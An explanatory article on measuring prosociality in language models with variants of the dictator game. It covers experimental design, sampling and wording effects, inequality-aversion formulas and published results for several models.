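# Testing prosociality in language models with variants of the dictator game

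## The dictator game, its variants and the question they answer

The dictator game is an experiment from behavioural economics in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with a second player, the recipient, who must accept the split. Economists and psychologists use the dictator's choice to measure prosociality, the willingness to give something up so that others benefit. Researchers now also test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by describing the game in writing and noting how much the model gives in its reply.

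One reason to use several games is to check what a change to a model has done. Suppose a developer has retrained a model, or altered its internal activity while it answers, and it now gives 45 points out of 100 where it used to give 20. The change may have shifted a general disposition, which will also show when the model bargains or contributes to a common fund, or it may affect only the dictator game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, where they note that a generous choice can come from a pattern the model learned for social decisions in general or from cues in one particular setting. A single game cannot separate these explanations. A battery, which is a fixed set of games given to the same model under the same conditions and interpreted together, can at least narrow them down.

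### Rules and origin

The dictator game grew out of the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, one player also proposes a division, but if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. Many proposers offered an even split, either because they cared about fairness or because they feared a refusal. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler removed the option to refuse in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (1986). They asked 161 psychology students at Cornell University to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate, either by keeping $18 and giving $2 or by taking $10 each. The even split was chosen by 122 students (76%).

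In the second stage, a student could either take $5 and give $5 to someone who had split evenly before, or take $6 and give $6 to someone who had kept $18. 74% of the students chose the fair partner, which cost them a dollar. The first dictator experiment thus already included a form of punishment by an outsider.

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) gave the game its usual form. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, and each dictator could propose any division of $5 or $10. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) reports that in the $10 game, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3. Forsythe and colleagues also ran the ultimatum game, got significantly different outcomes, and concluded that fairness alone cannot explain how people behave in these games.

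Bolton and colleagues point out that "game" is not quite the right word, since only one person makes a decision. This also makes the selfish prediction simple. Let *E* be the endowment (the money or points a player has at the start) and *g* the gift. The dictator ends with *E* − *g*, which the recipient cannot change. Each unit given lowers this amount by one unit, so a player who wants only money sets *g* = 0.

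The argument that a self-interested dictator gives nothing assumes a one-shot game, in which the players meet only once. It also assumes privacy, because a dictator with an audience may gain from looking generous. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) argues conversely that an offer above nothing suggests a motive other than self-interest, if the player understands that the game is one-shot. This condition is easy to overlook when the player is a model. If the prompt doesn't say whether the players will meet again, it is unclear whether the model's offer is for a one-shot or a repeated game.

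### Four motives for giving

Dictators give a little over a quarter of the endowment on average. The simplest explanation is that they value what the recipient gains.

A dictator may also be following a norm, such as the rule that people split windfalls equally. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, set out a formula from earlier work in which falling short of a norm carries a psychological cost that grows with the square of the shortfall. Applied to the dictator game, for gifts below the norm *g\**, it reads

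*u* = (*E* − *g*) − *γ*(*g\** − *g*)²

where *u* is the dictator's satisfaction and *γ* is the strength of the wish to comply. The best gift is *g\** − 1/(2*γ*), or zero where that number is negative. With 100 points and a norm of 50, a player with *γ* = 0.05 gives 40, and a player with *γ* = 0.01 gives nothing. The recipient's welfare appears nowhere in the formula, yet the first player looks generous. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) take this idea a long way. They propose that people import norms into the laboratory, and that people differ in their play across public goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum games because they differ in sensitivity to those norms.

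Another possible motive for giving is direct reciprocity, which means helping someone because that same person may help in return later. The plain dictator game rules this out, so a tester can use it to check whether a model's giving depends on expected repayment. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of one model on invented documents that described AI users as either mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. The copies then played a trust game, in which the experimenter triples whatever the model sends and the other player may send some back. Copies trained on the friendly documents expected more back from strangers and sent them more than copies trained on the hostile ones. In a dictator version with the same tripling but no way to return anything, the friendly copies still gave more on average to a user of an AI assistant. Expected repayment therefore does not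 seem to account for the whole gap, though the evidence is only suggestive because the hostile copies varied a good deal from one training run to the next.

The last motive is reputation. In indirect reciprocity, people help someone because third parties who learn of it may help them later. In a laboratory, the third party could be the experimenter, since a dictator might worry about not being invited back for paid sessions after looking greedy. Bolton and colleagues tested whether being observed by the experimenter affects giving and found no effect, though an earlier study had reported one. In a milder form of this motive, people may give to think well of themselves, even if nobody else knows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists self-image concerns, altruism and fairness norms as the usual explanations for a dictator's gift.

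An anonymous, one-shot dictator game removes the prospect of repayment and most of the reputational benefit of giving, but it doesn't show whether a player gives out of concern for the recipient or to follow a norm. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no instruction about character, it gave away an average of 46.4% of its endowment. Either motive could explain that average, and so could imitation of how people write about fair splits.

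### The versions and what each adds

Fehr and Charness (2024) note that experimenters can bring features of real life, such as reputation or a lack of anonymity, into the laboratory and study them under controlled conditions. The table lists the versions in the battery. The selfish predictions for the plain, public goods and third-party punishment games follow *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023), and the predictions for the other games apply the same reasoning.

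| Version | What is added | What a selfish player would do | Motive the addition brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dictator game | Nothing | Give nothing | None beyond concern for the other and the norm of an equal split |
| Needy recipient | A description of the recipient as poor or otherwise deserving | Give nothing | Concern for someone in need, or a norm of helping such people |
| Repeated | Further rounds with the same partner | Give nothing if the partner can never repay, or if both know which round is the last; otherwise perhaps give | Expecting a return |
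| Observed | Other people who learn of the choice | Give nothing if they cannot affect the dictator later; otherwise give while a good name is worth more than the gift | Wanting a good name |
| Public goods | Several contributors and a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally | Contribute nothing, as long as each point put in brings the contributor back less than a point | Concern for the group, and willingness to contribute if others do |
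| Third-party punishment | An observer who can pay to cut the dictator's earnings | As observer, never pay; as dictator facing a selfish observer, give nothing | Enforcing a norm on someone else's behalf; for the dictator, fear of punishment |

When a tester adds need, repetition or an audience to the dictator game, the effect is measured by subtraction. The need effect is giving in the needy-recipient version minus giving in the plain game, and the repetition and reputation effects are calculated the same way. The difference isolates the effect of the added feature only if the rest of the game stays the same. *Emergence of Fairness Behavior Driven by Reputation-Based Voluntary Participation* (2023), a mathematical study, models a game that combines several features. Its players carry a good or bad reputation from round to round, and some of them can also refuse to play. A comparison between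 that game and the plain one could not show whether repetition, reputation or the option to refuse had changed giving.

The meaning of a larger gift also depends on the row. A selfish player has no reason to give to a needy stranger in private, but may have a good reason to give in front of an audience. A model that became more generous only when it could gain by it would have become more strategic rather than more prosocial.

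By a strict definition, public goods and third-party punishment games are not dictator games. A public goods game has no dictator, because everyone contributes to the pot and draws on it. Third-party punishment has a dictator, but researchers are often studying the observer's choice. Bartoš and Levely nonetheless call third-party punishment a variant of the dictator game, and *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes it as a dictator game with an extra stage. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games was stricter and left out 76 experiments as fundamentally different, according to Lehtinen's *An Outline of the Dictator Game* (2024). It excluded some because they kept a sanction and some because they limited the dictator's options, although the original Cornell experiment did both.

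The battery includes the two games anyway because they measure behaviour that a plain division of money cannot show: contributing alongside others and paying to oppose unfairness. In both, as in plain giving, the player starts with an endowment and chooses a number, and the selfish choice is zero. Economists have long used such games together. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) presents a range of them for social scientists, and Bartoš and Levely explain that researchers combine the games to separate one social preference from another. However, researchers should not subtract plain giving from these scores, because part of each point in the pot comes back to the contributor and a point spent on punishment makes another player poorer.

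### How a model plays

A model plays the game by completing a text. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the prompt first tells the model that it is in a game. The model has 100 points and its partner has none, and the model must decide how many to give. *Sparks of Rationality* uses pots from $5 to $15, lists the whole-dollar amounts the model may give, and words the question in several ways.

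Models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different gifts on different runs. Testers therefore collect many answers and study their distribution. *MetaSteer* (2026), for instance, ran each condition of its games 200 times. However, repeating one prompt doesn't show how much the results depend on its wording. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that a model's responses can depend too heavily on particular phrases or even on punctuation.

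When a language model plays the dictator game, no money changes hands, so the cost that the definition of prosociality requires is a number in a described situation. It is unclear how much this matters even for people. Forsythe and colleagues found that paid and unpaid dictators gave differently, while Engel's meta-analysis, as Lehtinen summarizes it, found no significant difference between hypothetical and paid play. An experimenter can settle the matter for people by paying them, but can't make the same comparison with a model.

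### Ways to change a model, and what would count as a changed disposition

The lightest intervention is a persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of character to be. Zhang and colleagues used two prompts that differed in a single word. Their model gave 49.1% of the endowment when told to be a generous decision-maker and 22.1% when told to be a selfish one.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. It changes the model's stored parameters, so the effect remains when the prompt changes. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it answers. If *h* is the activity at some point in the network and *v* is the direction, the model continues from *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. Zhang and colleagues computed *v* from the difference between the model's activity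 under the generous persona and under the selfish one. Positive values of *α* moved gifts toward an equal split, and negative values moved them toward zero.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering a model strongly against an "altruism" direction raised the amounts it offered. Extreme steering in either direction also produced mismatches between the model's stated reasoning and its final choice. A higher gift can therefore be a sign that steering has disrupted the model. This is one reason to include a placebo task, which has no social content and shows whether the intervention simply changed all numerical answers.

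In psychology, a trait is a lasting tendency and a state is a temporary condition. Sadness is a state, and *Sparks of Rationality* reports that inducing it made reasoning models (models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer) give more than they did in a neutral condition. This increase doesn't show that the models had become kinder in any lasting way. A persona prompt also produces a state, because its influence ends when the tester deletes it.

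"Trait-level shift" here means a change in a model's behaviour that appears across different games and wordings, not only in the one it was trained or steered on. The term describes how broad the change is, regardless of how long it lasts. Fine-tuning may permanently change how a model plays one game without affecting its behaviour anywhere else. A steering direction may change choices in many games at once, even though it works only while someone applies it.

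In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu compare persona instructions with fine-tuning. Persona instructions changed the average choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only modestly, and its choices stayed largely insensitive to the payoffs. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, each derived from an explicit formula for what an agent values, produced distinct types whose choices fitted their stated beliefs better. Chen and colleagues still require the profile to predict behaviour in situations outside the games that produced it. They do not accept internal consistency as proof, because a simple formula can summarise almost any set of choices.

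## Running the plain dictator game as a baseline

Testers subtract the plain game's score from the scores of the other versions, so a flaw in its design also distorts the measured effects of need, repetition and reputation. The prompt can be very short. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that it is a decision maker paired with another player. They ask it to divide $100 and to reply only with a whole number, the amount the other player receives. The model keeps the rest.

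This prompt doesn't specify whether the players will meet again, whether anyone else will learn of the choice, or how much money the other player already has. A tester who plans to run the whole battery should state these conditions in the plain game, because the other versions change them one at a time. The tester might write that the recipient is a stranger who starts with nothing, that the players will never meet again, and that nobody else will learn of the model's choice.

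### Setting up the choice

The prompt should also make clear whose money the model is dividing. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) described the game in three ways to ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). In one version, the model advised the dictator, "Player A". In the third-person version, it took the role of Player A, and in the first-person version, the prompt addressed it directly as a player. Mistral Small 3.1, a mid-sized model, recommended giving about 1% of the money as an adviser, but gave about 44% in the third-person version and 16% in the first-person one. Meta's Llama 4 Scout recommended about 1% as an adviser and gave about 45% as a player.

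When a model acting as an adviser makes a low offer, it may be looking after the person it advises, so the offer doesn't show that the model is selfish. A model that gives away a user's money loses nothing itself, so its gift is weak evidence of prosociality.

People also judge a model somewhat differently when it divides money for someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate eleven ways of splitting £10. Half read that a person had made the choice, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate, but they rated the model lower than the person for eight of the eleven splits. The gap was widest when the recipient got £4. A model that gives slightly less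 than half on a user's behalf may therefore attract more criticism than a person who made the same choice.

The recipient's label needs similar care. *Persona Vectors in Games* calls the players Agent 1 and Agent 2, which might suggest that the recipient is another AI system. The label "another player" doesn't specify whether the recipient is an AI.

People give away a smaller share of larger sums, according to Engel's 2011 meta-analysis as summarized in *Benevolent Dictators?*. Models show no common pattern. Cook and colleagues found that the sum made no meaningful difference, while in *Benevolent Dictators?* Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away a larger share of larger sums. Gemini was also far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", although both mean the same currency. An endowment of 100 points makes gifts easy to read as percentages, and repeating part of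 the test with another sum shows whether the result depends on that number.

Mentioning other wealth in the prompt can also change how much a model offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In the ultimatum game, nine of the ten offered a smaller share when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, though for some the difference was very small.

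Finally, the tester must decide whether to ask for a bare number, which is easy to read, or a free answer, which can reveal a misunderstanding. Asking for a justification changed average offers by no more than about 6 percentage points in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. But Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. This is a reason to give in the ultimatum game, where a refusal costs the proposer money. Cook and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by letting the recipient reject the offer, although the dictator then kept everything. It is safer to tell the model that the recipient makes no decision, and to check in separate runs that it can state the rules correctly.

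### Wordings, samples and readings

*Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the game and collected up to ten answers to each. This is a better use of 100 answers than repeating a single wording. Let *σ*<sub>w</sub> be the standard deviation of the average gift between wordings, and *σ*<sub>a</sub> the standard deviation of the answers to any one wording. With *W* wordings and *n* answers to each, the standard error of the overall average is

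√(*σ*<sub>w</sub>²/*W* + *σ*<sub>a</sub>²/(*Wn*))

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points both between wordings and between answers to the same wording. A hundred answers to one wording give a standard error of about 10 points, while ten answers to each of ten wordings give about 3.3. Collecting more answers to the same wording reduces only the error from variation between those answers.

The system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message, can also change the result. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference for most models. A much longer prompt from DeepSeek's own product made several models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Meta, markedly more generous, so the tester should report the system prompt and keep it fixed.

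There are several ways to turn the answers into numbers. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, each model read its own free answers and reported how much it had kept and given. *Persona Vectors in Games* used a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the amount. Either method can mix up the amounts kept and given, so it helps to record both and check that they add up to the endowment. It also helps to report how many answers were unusable, because the average will be biased if the discarded answers differ from the others. Polachek and colleagues asked for only a number, but could use just 1,256 of the 1,500 dictator answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

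Zhang and colleagues calculated the average gift from the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or number). They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid gifts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the average. For example, if a model assigns 60% to "50", 20% to "40", 10% to "0" and the rest to words, the average gift is (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0)/0.9, or about 42. This removes sampling error, but it requires access to the probabilities, and the model must answer without reasoning first. The average can also still vary with the wording of the prompt.

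### What people and models give

People give about 28% of the endowment on average, according to Engel's meta-analysis, but individual giving varies widely. In Forsythe and colleagues' $10 game, about as many dictators gave nothing as gave half.

The table shows how models behaved in the plain game, along with the design behind each result.

| Source | Models | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
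| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | $100, "another player", whole number, read from probabilities | 46.4% given on average |
| *Persona Vectors in Games* | Qwen 2.5-7B | $100, "Agent 2", decision with a short justification | 15% given on average |
| *Benevolent Dictators?* | Eight models from eight developers | $10 by default, ten wordings, free answers | Mostly equal splits; Qwen 2.5-7B kept more than half more often than the others |
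| Cook and colleagues | Ten open-weight models | Three perspectives, several sums; a rejected offer leaves everything with the dictator | Mostly near half when playing; Gemma 3 gave nothing |
| Polachek and colleagues | Ten models, most of them commercial | Five sums, number only; the prompt says that the lowest offer earns the most | Wide variation; DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave almost nothing |

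We can't attribute the gap between Llama at 46% and Qwen at 15% to the models alone, because the two experiments used different labels, answer formats and reading methods. But *Benevolent Dictators?* tested a larger Llama model and the same Qwen model with a single procedure, and Qwen again kept more, so at least part of the difference seems to come from the models. Most of the models in the table are small or have since been replaced, so anyone testing a newer model needs to measure a new baseline.

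Polachek and colleagues also used the plain game to test whether models' offers reflect the recipient's lack of power. A recipient in the ultimatum game can refuse the offer, so a player who cares only about money should offer at least as much there as in the dictator game. Only five of the ten models offered more when the recipient could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest sum), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five gave more when the recipient could not refuse, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the games.

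The wording of the prompts may also have lowered offers in the ultimatum game. Both prompts recommended the lowest offer to anyone who wants as much money as possible, but the ultimatum prompt gave a longer argument for it, explaining that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. The wording came from an earlier experiment in Indian villages, where the researchers chose it to produce low offers. Human proposers there offered 19% on average, compared with the usual 40% or so in ultimatum games, though the stakes were also unusually large. Because these prompts test how models respond to an argument for keeping the money, their results are a poor neutral baseline.

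### Why the standard formula predicts zero or half

Economists often explain giving by inequality aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known formula in 1999. For a dictator with endowment *E* who gives *g* to a recipient with nothing, it is

*U* = (*E* − *g*) − *β* max(*E* − 2*g*, 0) − *α* max(2*g* − *E*, 0)

where *U* is the dictator's satisfaction, *β* measures the dislike of having more than the other player, and *α* the dislike of having less. The dictator has *E* − *g* and the recipient has *g*, so the difference between them is *E* − 2*g*.

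Until the split is equal, each point given reduces the dictator's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, so satisfaction changes by 2*β* − 1. Beyond an equal split, each further point lowers satisfaction by 1 + 2*α*, so the dictator never gives more than half. The formula therefore predicts that the dictator gives half if *β* is above 1/2 and nothing if *β* is below 1/2. Only a dictator with *β* exactly equal to 1/2, who is indifferent among all gifts from zero to half, might give an amount in between.

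Real dictators often choose something in between, such as $3 out of $10. Cook and colleagues account for this by adding a random term, which makes better offers more likely but not certain. They estimate that Phi 4 is about 23 times as likely to offer half as to offer nothing, but slightly less than twice as likely to offer half as to offer 40%. The squared norm formula in the previous section produces intermediate gifts without randomness.

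Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all the models they fitted dislike inequality more than people do. They report the parameters as logarithms and use *α* for the dislike of having more, which reverses the usual labels. In the notation above, with the logarithms undone, *β* was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which fits that model's low offers. The human estimates they quote are about 0.42 and 0.49, so the eight models' values are higher whichever label applies.

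These values are hard to take literally. A player with *β* above 1 would destroy their own money to narrow the gap with the other player, even if nobody gained from it. A simpler explanation is that the models follow a rule to split evenly, which the formula can represent only by giving inequality a very large weight.

### The ceiling at an equal split

If a model already gives half, an increase in its prosociality is hard to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the generous persona barely raised the Llama model's giving, while the selfish persona more than halved it. This doesn't show that the model is harder to make generous than selfish, because a player who wants an equal outcome has no reason to give more than half. By the formula above, an intervention could raise *β* from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the gift.

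Models can give more than an equal split. Llama, Gemini and xAI's Grok often gave away most of the endowment in *Benevolent Dictators?*. But a test that detects only such unusually large gifts will miss many changes. Qwen 2.5-7B, at 15%, has much more room to increase its giving, which matters when comparing the results of steering the two models.

One solution is to vary how much the recipient gets for each point given. Zhang and colleagues also ran dictator games in which the recipient received four times the amount given, or a quarter of it. If each point given is worth *m* points to the recipient, giving one point narrows the gap by 1 + *m*, so the formula predicts giving when *β* is above 1/(1 + *m*). When *m* is 4, the threshold is 0.2 and the predicted gift is 20 points out of 100, which leaves both players with 80. When *m* is 1/4, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the predicted gift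 to 80.

The expensive version would reveal the hidden change from 0.6 to 0.9, because the predicted gift would jump from 0 to 80. But an equal outcome in this version leaves both players with only 20 points. A model that puts weight on the players' combined points might give nothing for that reason, so the tester should also run the cheap version.

### Adding an option to take

In the plain game, the dictator can give money or keep it all, but can't make the recipient worse off. People may give partly because the available choices suggest that giving is expected. List (2007) and Bardsley (2008) tested this possibility by also letting dictators take money from the recipient. Fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take.

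Inequality aversion can't explain this result. The value of giving another point, 2*β* − 1, is the same whether or not the menu includes taking, so anyone who gave half before should still give half. The norm formula can explain the result if the menu changes the norm. In the earlier example, a player with a norm of 50 gave 40 points out of 100. If the option to take lowers the norm to 10, the same player's best gift is zero, because neither giving nor taking is now close enough to the norm.

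The objection is especially strong for models. In the usual game with 100 points, 50 is both the equal split and the middle option, so a model that always picked the middle number would look perfectly fair.

Adding an option to take can help show whether a model is aiming for an equal outcome or choosing the middle of the allowed range. Suppose the dictator has 100 points, the recipient has 50, and the dictator may give up to 50. A gift of 25 leaves both with 75 and is also the middle of the range. If the dictator may also take up to 50, the middle moves to zero, but an equal outcome still requires a gift of 25. A model that still gives 25 is responding to the outcome, while one that drops to zero is probably responding to the range. The recipient must start with 50 points in both versions so that only the options change. The tester must also accept negative answers, which Zhang and colleagues'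 method for reading responses would discard.

### Human averages as a reference point

The human average of 28% helps a reader judge whether a gift is large or small, but it isn't a target for models, partly because a model could match it without behaving like people. A model that gave 28% every time would match the average, even though many people give nothing or half.

Developers also train assistants for purposes other than imitating people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. Using records of hundreds of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants, they measured how much probability each model assigned to what each person did. The base models predicted people's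 behaviour better in almost every direct comparison.

The average effect of post-training was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models improved with each generation. This suggests that a newer assistant may be a worse stand-in for a human participant than an older one. The experiments cover behaviour in general, though, so they don't show whether post-training raises or lowers giving in the dictator game.

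Telling the model to act like a person does not solve the problem. Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as a participant's age and education to the prompt barely improved predictions of what that participant did. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) found that human-like personas did not produce human-like giving in the dictator game itself. How closely a model matched people varied with the model and the prompt's wording, with no clear pattern.

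A developer may want an assistant to be more generous than the average person, or to keep a user's money unless the user says otherwise. To judge a change to a model, comparing its giving before and after the change is more useful than comparing it with people's giving. Both measurements should use the same wordings and the same method of reading the model's answers.

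## Varying how much the recipient needs the money

A model that gives 50 points out of 100 in the plain game may care how the recipient fares, or it may split any sum equally whoever the other player is. The needy-recipient version helps distinguish these explanations because it changes only the recipient's situation. If the model then gives a different amount, it is taking that situation into account, whereas if it still gives 50, that suggests it is following a fixed rule.

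### Procedure

The tester changes one sentence about the recipient and keeps the sum and the rest of the wording fixed. One version leaves need out, another mentions a low income, and another gives an urgent shortfall of a stated size, such as 30 points still missing from a bill due tomorrow. If the game uses points, the prompt should explain that the recipient can exchange them for money, so that it is clear how they would help pay a bill.

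The version that doesn't mention need should still contain a neutral sentence about the recipient, such as that they live in a medium-sized town. In the working paper *Poverty in dictator games* (2003), Brañas-Garza notes that dictators in earlier experiments gave more when they received information about the recipient. Without the neutral sentence, the measured effect of need would include the effect of knowing anything at all about the recipient.

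To calculate the need effect, it's best to use the same wordings with and without the need and subtract within each wording, so that anything a wording adds to both scores cancels out. Suppose each version has ten wordings with ten answers each, and the standard deviations are 10 points, as assumed in the previous section. If the two versions use different wordings, the standard error of the need effect is about 4.7 points. If they use the same wordings, and the need effect itself has a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points.

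### A worked example

Suppose the endowment is 100 points, and the recipient starts with nothing and needs 30. The table shows how much the dictator would give under several simple rules, both in this case and when the shortfall is 70.

| Rule | No need stated | 30 short | 70 short | Need effect at 30 | Need effect at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
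| Split equally | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Give what the recipient needs | 0 | 30 | 70 | +30 | +70 |
| Split equally unless a need is stated, then cover it | 50 | 30 | 70 | −20 | +20 |
| Give half or the shortfall, whichever is larger | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0 | +20 |

With a shortfall of 30, the equal-split rule gives more than the rule that meets the need exactly, so a large gift doesn't show that the model paid attention to the recipient's situation. The selfish rule and the equal-split rule both have a need effect of zero, so the tester should report the gift itself alongside the need effect to tell them apart.

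Testing only one shortfall can also mislead. A model that normally splits equally but covers a stated need would have a need effect of −20 at the smaller shortfall, which could be misread as dislike of needy people. Including the larger shortfall helps prevent this mistake. It also helps show whether models that already give half respond to need, since a small need may not change how much they give.

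How the prompt describes the shortfall also matters. If the recipient has 50 points and needs 80, they are still 30 short, but a gift of 25 now leaves both players with 75. Because 25 is close to the 30 needed, it would be hard to tell whether a model is equalizing outcomes or trying to meet the need. Keeping the recipient's starting amount at zero and changing only what they need avoids this problem.

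Finally, a model might give 30 just because 30 is the only other number in the prompt. The tester can check this by adding a version in which the recipient needed 30 points but somebody else has already provided them. A model that still gives 30 is probably copying the number, since the recipient no longer needs the points.

### What people do

Human dictators give much more to recipients who seem to deserve help. In Engel's meta-analysis, as Lehtinen summarizes it, about 36% of all dictators kept everything and about 5% gave everything away. When the recipient was deserving, such as a charity, fewer than 20% kept everything and more than 20% gave everything away. Dictators also gave less when the recipient had an endowment too, which suggests that they consider how much the recipient already has.

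*Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 1996), the best-known early experiment, replaced the anonymous student with a charity, and dictators gave more. However, a charity differs from a student in many ways besides need. It serves many people, and donating to it can be satisfying in itself. When experimenters reduced their own contribution to a charity by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave, participants still donated about 20% of their endowment on average, although the charity gained nothing.

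People may also follow a different norm when they give to a charity. In *Using social norms to explain giving behavior*, Sinha, Hoover and colleagues had the same participants give to an anonymous student and to a charity, and separately measured what participants thought others considered appropriate. Differences in giving closely followed differences in the norm, and participants cared roughly equally about following the norm in both games.

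Under the norm formula from the first section, a player with *γ* = 0.05 gives 10 points less than the norm. If a description of hardship raises the norm from 50 to 70, the gift rises from 40 to 60. This is a need effect of 20 points, even though the recipient's welfare doesn't appear in the player's formula. The test can therefore show that a gift depends on need without showing why.

*Poverty in dictator games* (Brañas Garza, 2006) varied what dictators knew about their human recipients. Each dictator had three €5 notes and three recipients, and didn't know they were in an experiment. Some dictators received no information about the recipients, while others learned that the recipients were poor. According to the earlier working paper, 46% of dictators in the poverty condition gave away all their money. In another condition, the recipients got medicines instead of cash.

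The notes may have contributed to that high figure. The dictator couldn't divide three notes equally among four people, and could treat the three recipients alike only by giving each of them one note or nothing. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two information conditions, which used the same notes, but it could bias a comparison of the 46% with the results of an ordinary dictator game.

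### Need and deservingness

A description of hardship often reveals who is to blame for it. Someone who can't pay the rent after a layoff and someone who can't pay it after gambling may be short by the same amount, but many people would rather help the former. Researchers who study attitudes to welfare have identified five criteria by which the public in Western countries judges claimants:

- control, or whether the claimant caused the hardship;
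- attitude, such as gratitude;
- reciprocity, or what the claimant has contributed to others;
- identity, or whether the claimant belongs to the same group as the person judging;
- need, or how severe the hardship is.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) uses these criteria to study how 14 models divide money among people asking for aid. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education and combined them with names that signal race and gender to make 600 requests. In one task, the model divides $10,000 among several requests.

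FairFund-Bench mainly tests for race and gender bias, but the appeals also vary in how much control the claimant had over what went wrong. In one set of five appeals, the claimant has lost income because they no longer have a working car. One version gives no cause. In the others, the claimant had an accident, put off repairs, crashed while driving drunk, or crashed while driving drunk and has since started counselling. Every version ends with the claimant two months behind on rent and worried about eviction, so the versions differ in how much the claimant is to blame but hardly in how much they need the money.

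The models responded strongly to blame. When all five versions appeared together, an equal share would have been $2,000 each. Claimants with an external cause received $469 more on average than those who had made an ordinary mistake, who in turn received $691 more than claimants with a stigmatized cause such as drunk driving. Stigmatized claimants who were taking steps to change received $795 more than those who were not, though one model, xAI's Grok 4.20, raised that average by giving them $3,508 more.

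Larger models generally followed the public's criteria more closely. Averaged over several comparisons of this kind, the effect was 1.33 standard deviations for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.46 for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. So if a description of need also implies blame, two models' need effects may differ because one model responds more strongly to blame.

FairFund-Bench also shows that most models do not follow a fixed rule of splitting money equally. The median model split the money equally every time when the requests differed only in names that signalled race or gender, but only 3% of the time when they differed in the cause of the hardship. A model that gives half to an anonymous stranger might likewise do so because the prompt contains no reason to do anything else.

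But the benchmark can't replace a dictator game with a needy recipient. The model can't keep any of the money, so it gives up nothing by favouring one claimant. The benchmark also never mixes medical, rent and education requests in the same prompt, so the models never weigh one kind of need against another. Lukk did not give the task to people, so we don't know whether their gaps would be larger or smaller than the models'.

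A tester can separate need from blame in a dictator game by describing the same event with and without a remaining shortfall. For instance, the recipient's car broke down after they put off repairs, and either insurance covered the cost or they are still 30 points short. Running the same pair with an accident instead of neglect would show whether the model's response to need depends on who was at fault.

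### Distress and the cost of helping

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tests whether AI models help other AI models. The researchers define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them, though they measure only behaviour that looks like it. They tested five models in seven settings that resembled real work. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved this way 38% of the time, and the other four models 27–32% of the time. The researchers are based at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

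Sympathetic language from a model is weak evidence of how much it would give up for another model. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another model could work, but it almost never comforted a model that had received abusive comments. Claude was more generous with comfort than with practical help.

In another experiment by Cassel and colleagues, Claude could continue its own task or abandon it to help another model, whose message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude kept working when the distress was absent, mild or moderate, but was extremely likely to help when it was high or extreme. Comparing only no distress with moderate distress would have shown no effect, which is another reason to use several levels of need.

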